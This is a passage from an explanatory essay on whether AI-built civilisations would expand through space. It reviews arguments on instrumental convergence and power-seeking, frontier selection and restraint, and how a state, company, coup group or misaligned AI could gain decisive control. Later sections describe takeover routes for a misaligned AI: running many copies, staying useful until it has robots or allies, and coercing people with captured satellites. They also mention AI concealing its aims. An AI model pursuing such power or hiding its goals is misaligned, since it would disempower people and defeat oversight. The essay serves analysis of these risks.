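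The bias towards actions that leave more choices open later still seems to favour expansion. A civilisation that settles another star gains choices about what to do there, and it normally keeps the choices it had at home. Waiting could also keep its options open, but the expansion of space slowly carries galaxies out of reach. The argument fails if the civilisation loses control of its colonies, because the colonies would then make those new choices themselves.

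Random desires are also a poor model of real AI systems, whose developers train them for particular tasks. Gallow accepts this as a fair concern and sets it aside. Training could make an AI cautious, but it could also make it more interested in resources than an agent with random desires would be, for example if its task were to increase a company's profits over many years.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the convergence thesis with a more general model. In this model, an agent moves through a tree of decisions and chance events towards a final outcome. Each branch gives it access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one branch offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, an agent that maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by choosing the larger set, whatever its goals.

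In most real choices, the options are hard to rank by how much power they offer. One option may give an agent more money and another more allies, and each may open possibilities that the other closes. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Convergence therefore predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. A lone civilisation with mature technology and an empty galaxy around it comes close to that condition, while an AI deciding whether to request a second server does not.

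### Expansion needs less than takeover

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The usual argument for AI catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the main arguments for it fail to establish it. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law also matter.

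Thorstad also does not think that misalignment is enough to support the strongest claim. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The strongest claim requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or values some other goal enough to outweigh it.

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking. Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled power as the ability to reach valuable states and argued that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and again in the 2026 paper, that such theorems do not establish catastrophic power-seeking. Tarsney adds that they rely on narrow assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, for example, divide the environment into separate regions and fix the rules by which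 resources in one period produce more in the next, which resembles settling space more than doing office work.

Thorstad's objection weakens the case for expansion much less than the case for takeover. A civilisation unwilling to disempower anyone might still expand into star systems that have no inhabitants. The Solar System is an exception, since a Dyson swarm there could block sunlight that people need.

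Thorstad examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the catastrophe argument. Carlsmith, as quoted by Tarsney, holds that an AI with problematic objectives will generally have reason to gain power "other things equal". For this to be true, the AI must be able to make and carry out complex plans, consider seizing power as one of them, and care about outcomes far enough ahead to win power and then use it. An AI that cares only about today's deliveries, for example, gains nothing from a takeover that would last a year.

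Even then, the attempt is rational only if

pS + (1 − p)F − H > B,

where p is the chance of success, S is the value of success, F is the value of failure, H is the AI's aversion to the necessary steps, such as lying or killing, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative. Let S be 100 and F be 0. If the peaceful alternative is worth 80 and the AI has no aversion to the steps, it needs more than an 80% chance of success. An aversion worth 15 raises the threshold to 95%. An AI that was almost certain to succeed might try for a small gain, but a weaker AI with a good peaceful alternative would not.

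An attempt to settle an empty star system is much easier to justify, because failure usually loses only a probe and nobody has to lie or kill. If a star is worth more than a thousand probes, a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it makes sending a probe worthwhile.

### What trained systems have done

Some trained systems have gathered resources they did not need. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. In another case, from Shah and colleagues (2022), an agent trained where trees were abundant learned to chop them as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

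Both agents had learned to value something that merely accompanied success in training. This is not instrumental convergence, because an agent that reasoned about means and ends would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough for the chests, and would have left some trees to regrow. A civilisation could come to value expansion in the same way, without any long-term plan that required it. Thorstad replies that such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

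Thorstad also tested GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad told the model to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system that aimed to disempower people would have good reason to hide it. Neither the conversation nor the games tested goals that extend over centuries.

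### Selection at the frontier

Suppose 100 factions hold one star each, and 99 of them are content with that. The other doubles its holdings every thousand years by settling empty stars. After ten doublings it has 1,024 stars, or 91% of all settled stars. Distance would eventually slow the doubling, but the other factions' holdings would not grow at all.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) developed this idea into a mathematical model. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and send out more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in their values or that their values can change, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it. Expansion must also last long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead.

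A colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds, if each costs C. If it must launch A seeds for one to survive the journey, the expected number of survivors is

G = R/(CA).

The speed of the frontier is the distance between one colony and the next, divided by the time from one landing to the next. Suppose a colony grows for 40 years and then sends seeds 30 light years at half of light speed. The journey takes 60 years, so the frontier advances 30 light years per century, or 30% of light speed. If the colony launched after only 20 years, the frontier would move at 37.5% of light speed, but the colony would have fewer resources and could send fewer seeds.

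The fastest strategy therefore launches as early as it can while keeping G at 1, meaning that an average of one seed from each colony survives. If two survived, some colonists could give up part of that growth for extra speed and move ahead of the rest. Frontier colonists would also put much of their resources into tougher seeds. With a constant risk per light year, doubling the seeds' resistance would raise a survival rate of one in a trillion to one in a million.

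*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes a hard life for colonists near the leading edge, who spend little on luxuries and neglect the long-term future of the places they use. Some may want only to win the race, but the model does not require that, because colonists who prefer comfort fall behind.

Colonists who win the race to the frontier may not hold most of the resources. In the 1998 model, few colonists remain far behind the leading edge, and vast resources there go unused. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. In the 2008 version, a few colonists might stay behind at some oases and develop whole regions. Hanson assumes that they could defend an oasis with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it. If so, descendants of the fastest expanders would keep most of the territory.

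Selection for speed would do little to determine how those descendants use their speed. A faction that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people can race at full speed and build homes for them afterwards. The instructions for building them would add almost nothing to the few grams of instructions that a probe already carries. Hanson thinks competition would select against colonists who stay behind, but only weakly. A faction with aims besides speed could therefore keep up if it was willing to postpone them.

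Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations and so gives competition less time to act. Colonists moving in hops of ten light years would need 10,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. By then, a strategy that left 0.1% more descendants per generation would have an advantage of about 22,000 to one. After the two or three generations in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the advantage would be at most 0.3%, so the values of whoever launched the first probes would matter far more.

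The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that selection works in the opposite direction, because aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves before they could spread. They said the survivors' peaceful habits would have to hold for practically every state and individual. One expansionist faction that avoided destroying itself would be enough to start Hanson's race.

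A strong central government could prevent the race if it kept colonists' values nearly uniform and every colonist helped enforce them. Hanson thinks the crucial period would begin when competitive interstellar travel first became possible. While the home system was still growing quickly, it could send richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake anyone who left without permission. Once growth slowed and technology stopped improving, unauthorised colonists would be much harder to catch. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the whole set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

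## Outcomes in which the civilisation stays small, quiet or dormant

Some writers explain the absence of visible aliens by suggesting that advanced civilisations could spread through the Galaxy but do not want to, or that they spread without leaving much trace. The same suggestions can serve as forecasts for an artificial civilisation from Earth. They are easier to believe as forecasts, because they have to be true of only one civilisation rather than of every old civilisation within reach of us.

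### Losing interest

In the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested a reason a civilisation might not expand across the galaxy. He traces the appeal of such expansion to prestige and romance. As Ivliev summarises the suggestion, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand strategic decisions to AI, which gives prestige and romance no weight.

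Popov's argument works only if the AI has no better reason to expand. Ivliev objects that a decision is rational only relative to some goal, and that an AI whose goal was to preserve life or knowledge would have good reason to send something to other stars. An AI working for people who wanted glory for its own sake would also plan the most glorious expansion it could, unless it was free to overrule them.

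*A Less Terrifying Universe* (Corbet, 2025) suggests that civilisations might stop exploring out of boredom and fear. It assumes that technology levels off far below what a Dyson swarm requires, and that the Galaxy contains perhaps 100,000 civilisations at about the same level. Carrying goods between stars would rarely be profitable, so explorers would gain mainly knowledge, and they would learn less from each new visit. A growing population of intelligent, self-copying probes might also turn on its makers. After enough encounters with civilisations much like their own, the explorers would decide that another one was not worth the risk.

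The fear seems reasonable for machines too, since an AI might be no better than people at guaranteeing what its distant copies will want. The levelling-off is harder to accept. Corbet infers from the fall in US energy use per person since 1979 that a civilisation with a stable population may not need much more power, but an artificial civilisation could create new members whenever it had the power to run them. Corbet also cites signs that technical progress is slowing, and in December 2025 considered AI far from general intelligence. METR's time-horizon results from a year later suggest the opposite for software, but they did not cover energy or spacecraft.

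### When more resources add little

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that old machine societies would gain too little from a galaxy to bother taking it. The argument uses a strict definition. A benefit f(x) from resources x has diminishing returns if, for every whole number n,

f(x) ∈ O(x<sup>1/n</sup>),

which means that f eventually grows no faster than the square root of x, the cube root, or any other root. A logarithm passes this test and a square root fails it. The definition is strict because an agent can make up for a square root with a manageable amount of extra work: squaring the result makes it linear again. Any fixed power of a logarithm still grows more slowly than every root.

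Vallstrom cites research in which human well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose a civilisation's well-being rises by one unit each time its energy supply doubles. Going from today's human energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, and going from one Sun to 100 billion takes another 37. Expanding across the Galaxy would therefore add almost as much well-being as growing to use all of the Sun's output, so logarithmic returns alone are a poor reason to stop at one star. Each extra star would add very little well-being, but spending the energy needed to reach it would also take very little away, as with satiable preferences.

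The other half of the argument is about cooperation. Vallstrom describes foragers who survive unlucky days by sharing large catches. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters of large game succeeded about once every 37 hunting days in the wet season. Someone with more meat than they can use gives up little by sharing it, so natural selection can favour sharing. AIs that copy themselves with variation would face similar selection pressure. Vallstrom expects them to need a very good reason for any project that affected a whole galaxy.

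The evidence from people is mixed. Vallstrom notes that homicide and birth rates have fallen as societies became richer, and that some measures of tolerance have risen. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. When the sum is larger, players refuse unfair offers less often, but proposers offer a smaller share. In some experiments, people lied more readily for bigger rewards.

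Respect for others gives a cooperative society a reason to leave inhabited planets alone, but not empty stars. Human well-being may also be a poor guide to what machines would want, since a machine that wanted as much computation as possible could use a second galaxy as fully as the first. Vallstrom accepts that some projects, such as attempts to save energy for the distant future, might escape diminishing returns, and suggests that astronomers look for such projects.

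### Turning inward

In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposed that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers and end in something like a black hole. Dense computers have an advantage because no signal can travel faster than light. A signal takes about 16 minutes to cross Earth's orbit but only about 33 trillionths of a second to cross a centimetre. The parts of a mind spread across a Dyson swarm would therefore take far longer to communicate than those of a mind in a small box.

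This would matter a great deal to a civilisation that behaved as a single mind and cared mainly about speed. But many tasks do not need such close contact. A million separate minds could each run at its own star without waiting for the others. Ivliev points out that a dense civilisation could also send a few probes elsewhere while keeping almost all of its activity in one place.

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski of OpenAI raise a related possibility in *The Eternal Complement*. The essay appeared on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* blog on 1 October 2026, and 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路* contains a Chinese translation. Posts on the blog give only their authors' views, according to *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026).

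Asirvatham and Mokski treat good ideas and the laboratories, factories and institutions that carry them out as economic complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. How much of this support a superintelligence would need depends on how far it could reason before it needed new data from the physical world. In a "civilisation of depth", it would get most of its knowledge from pure reasoning, simulation and data that people had already collected, and would run only the few experiments that mattered. Such a civilisation could learn a great deal without growing much. Asirvatham and Mokski suggest that the Galaxy might contain many brilliant societies that never needed to leave home.

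In a "civilisation of width", nature is too complicated for this. A superintelligence might take an afternoon to design experiments that need a century to run. The essay's historical examples mostly fit this view. Galileo's telescope could be held in the hand, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations. Asirvatham and Mokski also cite a finding by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The essay leaves open whether much better minds would reverse this trend.

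Even a civilisation of width might stay near one star. Drug trials need many patients and particle physics needs large machines, but neither needs a second planetary system, and results from a laboratory 100 light years away would take a century to arrive. Depth removes only one motive for expansion, because a civilisation that knew all of physics could still want more computers, more people or more places in which to survive a disaster.

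### Waiting for a colder universe

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that old civilisations might be dormant. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. It starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information when the computer releases its heat into surroundings at temperature T:

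E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin. Computers have to erase bits to correct errors, among other things, so a fixed store of energy allows more computation in colder surroundings. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 2.7 K today. As the universe expands, space will cool towards a floor of about 2 × 10<sup>-30</sup> K, which it will approach in a little over a trillion years.

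| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum energy per erased bit | Bits one joule can erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> J | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Empty space today | 2.7 K | 3 × 10<sup>-23</sup> J | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Empty space in the far future | 2 × 10<sup>-30</sup> K | 2 × 10<sup>-53</sup> J | 5 × 10<sup>52</sup> |

Waiting seems to multiply the possible computation by about 10<sup>30</sup>. The gain would appeal to an agent that wanted as much computation as possible and did not mind when it happened. The agent would have to guard its stockpile extremely well, because the gain would be cancelled over a trillion years if the yearly chance of losing everything were higher than about one in 17 billion.

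Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the gain does not exist. Erasing a bit moves its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. The calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating the cosmic background, but the universe today is full of matter far from its most disordered state, which can take in entropy directly. For example, a computer with blank memory can swap each used bit for a blank one, so a million blank bits allow a million erasures. This one-for-one rate does not depend on the temperature of space, so it will be the same in a trillion years.

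If they are right, a civilisation that sleeps gains nothing for the risk it takes. It also loses resources, since the Sun alone turns about four million tonnes of matter into light every second. Even a civilisation that wanted to compute later would have reason to start collecting matter early, and perhaps to stop stars from burning. Vallstrom suggests that interference with the formation of stars or black holes might be detectable.

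### Expanding without being noticed

Ivliev agrees with Popov that a rational AI would have little use for a galactic empire, but thinks it would still make backups, using ten-kilogram probes that carry archives, genomes, scientific instruments and repair equipment. A probe launched at 10% of light speed could cross the Galaxy's disk in about a million years. The launch would take a hundred times as much energy as one at 1% of light speed, but an industry generating 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would produce that much in half a second.

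Such an expansion would be hard to see. The probes would hibernate for long periods, transmit rarely, keep away from living worlds and make only a limited number of copies. Ivliev thinks the backups are worthwhile if

pV > c,

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of surviving it and c is the share of the energy budget that the backups use. Let V be 1, the value of the whole budget. For an industry with 10<sup>16</sup> watts, launching one of the slower probes every year would use about one part in seven billion. If manufacture, braking and failures made the programme a million times more expensive, a disaster risk of one in 7,000 would still justify it.

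The inequality omits the danger that Corbet emphasises. If r is the chance that a colony's descendants come back and destroy their makers, the condition becomes pV > c + rV. A civilisation that faced a 1% risk at home and a 2% risk from its own colonies would do better without them.

The need for insurance also doesn't justify many colonies. If each backup has an independent 50% chance of surviving, ten backups leave about a one-in-1,000 chance of losing them all, and thirty leave about one in a billion. Vallstrom makes the same point about duplication in general. Insurance could therefore explain a few dozen outposts, but Ivliev expects between a million and a billion. Additional copies would also not protect against a fault they all shared.

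Ivliev assumes that the founders could limit copying and shut down any outpost. A report of trouble from an outpost 100 light years away would take a century to reach home, and the shutdown order would take another century to get back. Across the Galaxy, each message could take up to 100,000 years. The expansion would stay quiet only if the outposts kept obeying limits that nobody nearby could enforce.

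### The problem of exceptions

A civilisation stays small only if nobody who can leave ever does. Ivliev considers this the main objection to theories of restraint, because rational agents with different values will make different choices. Corbet likewise suggests that the weakest part of the case for boredom may be that it requires every civilisation to refrain from sending self-copying probes. The table shows the chance that all factions stay at home if each decides independently.

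| Chance that one faction stays | 10 factions | 100 factions | 1,000 factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Factions that share a culture or run copies of the same AI would not decide independently, so the true chance that all of them stay home could be much higher. But every generation would have to make the same choice, because one successful launch may be impossible to undo. To have an even chance of staying home for ten million years, a civilisation would have to keep the risk of a breakaway below about one in 140,000 per century.

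The same reasoning applies to quiet expansion. If factions' values differ enough that some will insist on sending probes, one faction may also want to build Dyson swarms.

One exception might not fill the Galaxy, though. In a 1998 model that Ivliev describes, Geoffrey Landis assumed that colonies can travel only a limited distance and that some lose interest in founding others. If each colony founds 0.8 new ones on average, a single breakaway leads to a total of about five colonies before expansion stops. At 0.99 the total is about 100, and above 1 the expansion can continue indefinitely. Colonies that inherit their founders' eagerness to move on would raise the average, which is the selection effect in Hanson's model. Probes sent directly from home to many stars would not depend on later generations.

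Restraint would be more secure if something enforced it. A limit on technology would bind everyone, but the plans for slow probes rely on known physics. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have suggested that civilisations collapse if they expand too quickly. Even then, a civilisation could expand slowly, or a faction might launch its probes before the collapse.

A government could also forbid launches. An illegal probe travelling at 1% of light speed would be only a tenth of a light year away after ten years, and an interceptor launched then at 10% of light speed would catch it in about 13 months. Finding a cold ten-kilogram object at that distance would be much harder than reaching it, so the government would need to watch every place where someone could build a launcher. A government with that much control over the Solar System's industry could enforce the ban for as long as it wanted, but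 nobody else could stop it from expanding if it changed its mind.

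## How one power could take control of everything within reach

A power that could stop everyone else from launching probes would probably already have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take complete control. Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on how rivals can respond. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few of them for most of that time and never tried to conquer the Soviet Union.

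### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two powers have the same technology and begin with equally large industries, but one begins earlier. Once both are growing, the leader's industry is larger by a factor of

2<sup>L/D</sup>,

where L is the head start and D is the time each industry takes to double. If industry doubles every five years, a one-year head start makes the leader 1.15 times as large as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same head start makes the leader 4,096 times as large.

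The table also shows the leader's share if both powers drew on a shared stock of resources until it ran out and kept what they took. The last column assumes that a power needs five times its rival's resources to defeat it.

| Doubling time | Leader's size after a one-month head start | After a one-year head start | Share of a common stock, one-year head start | Head start needed for a fivefold lead |
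|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.01 times | 1.15 times | 53% | 11.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 2 times | 67% | 2.3 years |
| 7 months | 1.10 times | 3.3 times | 77% | 16 months |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4,096 times | 99.98% | 10 weeks |

The leader does not get further ahead in relative terms while both powers grow at the same rate. If it runs out of room and the follower does not, the follower catches up. With monthly doublings, a leader that stopped growing when it was 4,096 times as large would be only 64 times as large six months later, and the follower would draw level after a year. A leader that does not use its advantage to defeat the follower can keep it only if:

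- resources are finite, so that whatever the leader takes is unavailable to others,
- the first power to claim a resource can hold on to it,
- rivals cannot copy the leader's technology and grow faster than it does, and
- rivals do not combine against the leader while they are still strong enough.

Imitation could undo even a very large lead. If industry doubles every month, a one-year lead amounts to a 4,096-fold gap. A follower that learned from the leader's mistakes and doubled every 20 days, while the leader still took 30, would close that gap in two years. Coalitions matter most when growth is slow. If industry doubles every five years, two followers a year behind would together have more of it than the leader, but with monthly doubling it would take more than 4,096 such followers to exceed the leader.

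### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. This has not been possible in recent history, because countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years and their relative sizes have changed slowly. Davidson thinks growth could speed up continuously after AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. Output could then pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

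The model gives each country an output of

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub>/(1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t),

where Y<sub>0</sub> is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Suppose country A starts with 60% of world output and country B with 40%. By the time A has grown tenfold, B has grown only 2.5-fold, and A has 86% of the total. When A has grown a hundredfold, B has not quite tripled, and A has 98%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

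Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if the US economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise to about 73%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

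No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced computer chips runs through several. Davidson thinks a leader could still cut itself off from trade without losing its lead. If the break reduced every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output, and at the growth rates in question it might recover within months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten a break to get terms that let it pull ahead.

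Davidson is least certain about whether other countries could keep up by imitating the leader. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented elsewhere. After AGI, the quickest way for American AI companies to profit might be to sell advice to German factories, whose workers would build the first advanced robots. Those robots would then build more in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, make its own citizens poorer for a time and exclude friendly democracies. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

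Secrets might be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research. In a comment on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader points out that no human employees would then know enough to leak anything important, and a human spy could not join a company made up of AIs. Secrecy would protect the research better than the products, since a rival that obtained a robot could take it apart. The reader also thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

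A coalition formed to outgrow others might break up. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

One power could win control at any of three stages. It might dominate Earth through the most capable AI or machines that copy themselves. If no power does, one might take most of the Sun's energy. If several powers share that energy too, the contest moves to the other stars of the galaxy.

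On Earth, a fast-growing power would soon reach other countries' borders. It could buy more land, conquer it or build at sea, but it could not claim land just by arriving first, because other countries already hold it. Military technology, persuasion and control of other countries' computers may therefore matter more at this stage than how much industry the power has.

Space offers far more energy than Earth does, and hardly anyone has a claim to it yet. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight that the Sun emits. A Dyson swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned a third of that into usable power would supply about seven billion times the 18 terawatts people use now, which no economy confined to Earth could match.

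Davidson describes two ways these resources could help a leader. One is by making a temporary lead permanent. A country that produced 90% of world output because it had better technology would lose its lead once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. If it had claimed 90% of the Solar System by then, though, it would stay ahead, because its rivals would have equally good machines but only a ninth as many resources. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a company could do the same.

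The other way to take control is to turn a modest lead into a nearly complete one. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the new resources, or it might take more than 90% if arriving first gave it a large enough advantage. Davidson leaves this open. Competition for sunlight may favour a single winner, because a power that builds closer to the Sun can shade collectors farther out. Rivals could build closer still, until their collectors overheated. The power with the most heat-resistant design might then take most of the light, unless its rivals attacked its collectors or the powers had agreed to share it.

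A power that ignored the Sun and headed straight for other stars would probably lose to one that stayed. If its probe took 400 years to reach a star four light years away, a rival could spend 390 of those years building a swarm, launch a probe at half the speed of light and still arrive first. The rival might also be able to intercept the slower probe on the way.

If several powers each controlled a large part of the Sun's energy, any one of them would find it much harder to take control of the whole galaxy. They could all launch fast probes at about the same time, and distance favours a defender. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and news of the result takes a century to return. Meanwhile, the defender can rebuild with local energy and materials. Lasting control by one power is therefore more likely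 to begin inside the Solar System.

### Control of access to space

If one power controls access to space, it could secure the Sun's energy before any rival is able to compete for it. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes how SpaceX came to dominate the world launch market and compares it to the chartered companies that European states once used to trade and rule overseas.

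In a podcast that Forethought published in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss why SpaceX could give the US about 99% of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. If every power's space industry began in proportion to its launch capacity, American industry would start 99 times as large as everyone else's combined, and it would keep that ratio while all of them grew at the same rate. This lead equals 6.6 doublings, or less than seven months of growth if industry doubles monthly. A rival whose machines copied themselves faster could still catch up. The podcast also discusses advantages of starting first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more practice with space robotics and materials that don't have to be lifted from Earth.

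Other countries are already copying the technology. According to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026), China first recovered an orbital-class booster in the summer of 2026, and the Chinese start-up LandSpace recovered its own a few weeks later. That same week, President Trump signed a policy that aims for more than 1,000 American launches and re-entries a year by 2030.

A lead in space launch would give far more power if the leader could also stop others from launching. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states able to intercept rockets or satellites could keep their rivals out of space. The Forethought podcast discusses whether the US could do this with the space-based interceptors it plans for Golden Dome, its missile-defence system, and whether those interceptors could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the US to build the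 capability but not to use it. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

Debris is a less promising way to close off space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* concludes that a power could make the most useful orbits unusable, but rockets could probably still pass through them except under very pessimistic assumptions. The longer version, *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), is a rough research note, and Forethought acknowledges that much better methods of blocking launches may exist.

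Taking over existing satellites would achieve less. An AI that controlled hundreds of commercial satellites but nothing on the ground could disrupt navigation, phone networks and broadcasting, and threaten further disruption to make demands. It probably could not rule for long. Satellites carry less than 5% of global communications, and most services that depend on them have backups that could take over within hours to weeks. Governments could shut down ground stations, destroy the captured satellites and launch new ones, while the AI could not replace its losses. A complete failure of GPS would cost the US roughly $1 billion a day, about a tenth of the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic. The satellites would be more useful to an AI that already had forces on Earth.

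### How rivals could respond

A year's head start is decisive when industry doubles monthly, but powers with the same technology would have little reason to let a rival start a year earlier. Waiting a year would mean forgoing twelve doublings, which would take 360 years in an economy that doubles every 30 years. Every power that understood this would start as soon as it could, so the gaps would likely be weeks or months. A two-week head start would make the leader only about 1.4 times as large as its rival. A longer gap would need some other cause, such as a secret breakthrough, a monopoly on launches or a government that refused to believe growth could be so fast.

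Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. The factories, mines and rockets that begin the process are large and visible. Forethought expects that a country could not hide a speed-up in its AI development from a competitor with realistic spying and hacking abilities. In space, a swarm that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would give off more than two million times the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth, mostly as heat that infrared telescopes could detect.

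Rivals might not need a telescope to notice a swarm of solar collectors being built, but they would need to understand what they had seen. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the collectors would supply as much power as humanity uses today after about 13 of the 55 doublings. They would then cover roughly 6,000 square kilometres and could be mistaken for the power supply of a large mining business. At one doubling every seven months, rivals would still have more than 20 years to object or build their own swarm before the first was complete. With monthly doublings they would have three and a half years, and the leader would already be far ahead of anyone who had not started.

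A rival that expects to fall permanently behind also has a reason to attack early. It can do so with a smaller economy if it is able to do unacceptable damage, and nuclear weapons already give several states that ability. Collectors in orbit have little armour, and a young space industry depends on a few sites on Earth. The chance to retaliate may not last. If the leader's strength doubles every month while its rival stands still, it grows eightfold in three months, and the leader may find a way to stop missiles. The period just before a lead becomes decisive could therefore be the most dangerous for everyone, including the leader.

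### What changes with the kind of power

A state starts with territory, an army, tax revenue and the legal power to stop exports. But some of its companies want foreign customers, and in a democracy voters may dislike impoverishing their allies. Davidson thinks the US is currently too poorly coordinated to deliberately outgrow the rest of the world. An alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian countries might find this easier, since existing export controls on AI chips are a step in that direction.

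A company has better internal coordination but far fewer physical assets. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI, nine months before competitors catch up, and $1 trillion of equipment, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. Davidson calls this outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". With a doubling time of seven months, Binder's fastest rate for existing production methods, the company would reach only $2.4 trillion. It would then need about five years in total to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's equipment didn't grow.

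The company would also need its government to leave it alone, although any government would have strong security reasons to intervene. Intervening could be harder if the government depended on the company. "Governments depend on companies they cannot command," the economist Alessio Terzi told the Bennett School (2026) in a discussion of SpaceX and national security. But even a company that governs for a long time can lose that power. The East India Company had ruled large parts of India for decades before the British state took over its territories.

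A small group could take over a state instead of competing with it. Forethought describes three ways AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could have AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trusted, or a few people could have sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. Past coups needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, but an AI workforce could remove that need. The group would then have the state's resources without its internal disagreements. That would make it easier to block the spread of technology, and so to outgrow other countries.

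A misaligned AI has no territory or citizens, and at first it depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. It can compensate by running many copies that share the same goals, and by staying useful to people until it has robots or human allies. Its victory would be the only one of the four that left no human in charge, but people could survive. Forethought suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence and leave them a sovereign society on Earth, while it controlled resources outside the Solar System.

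### How likely people think an AI takeover is

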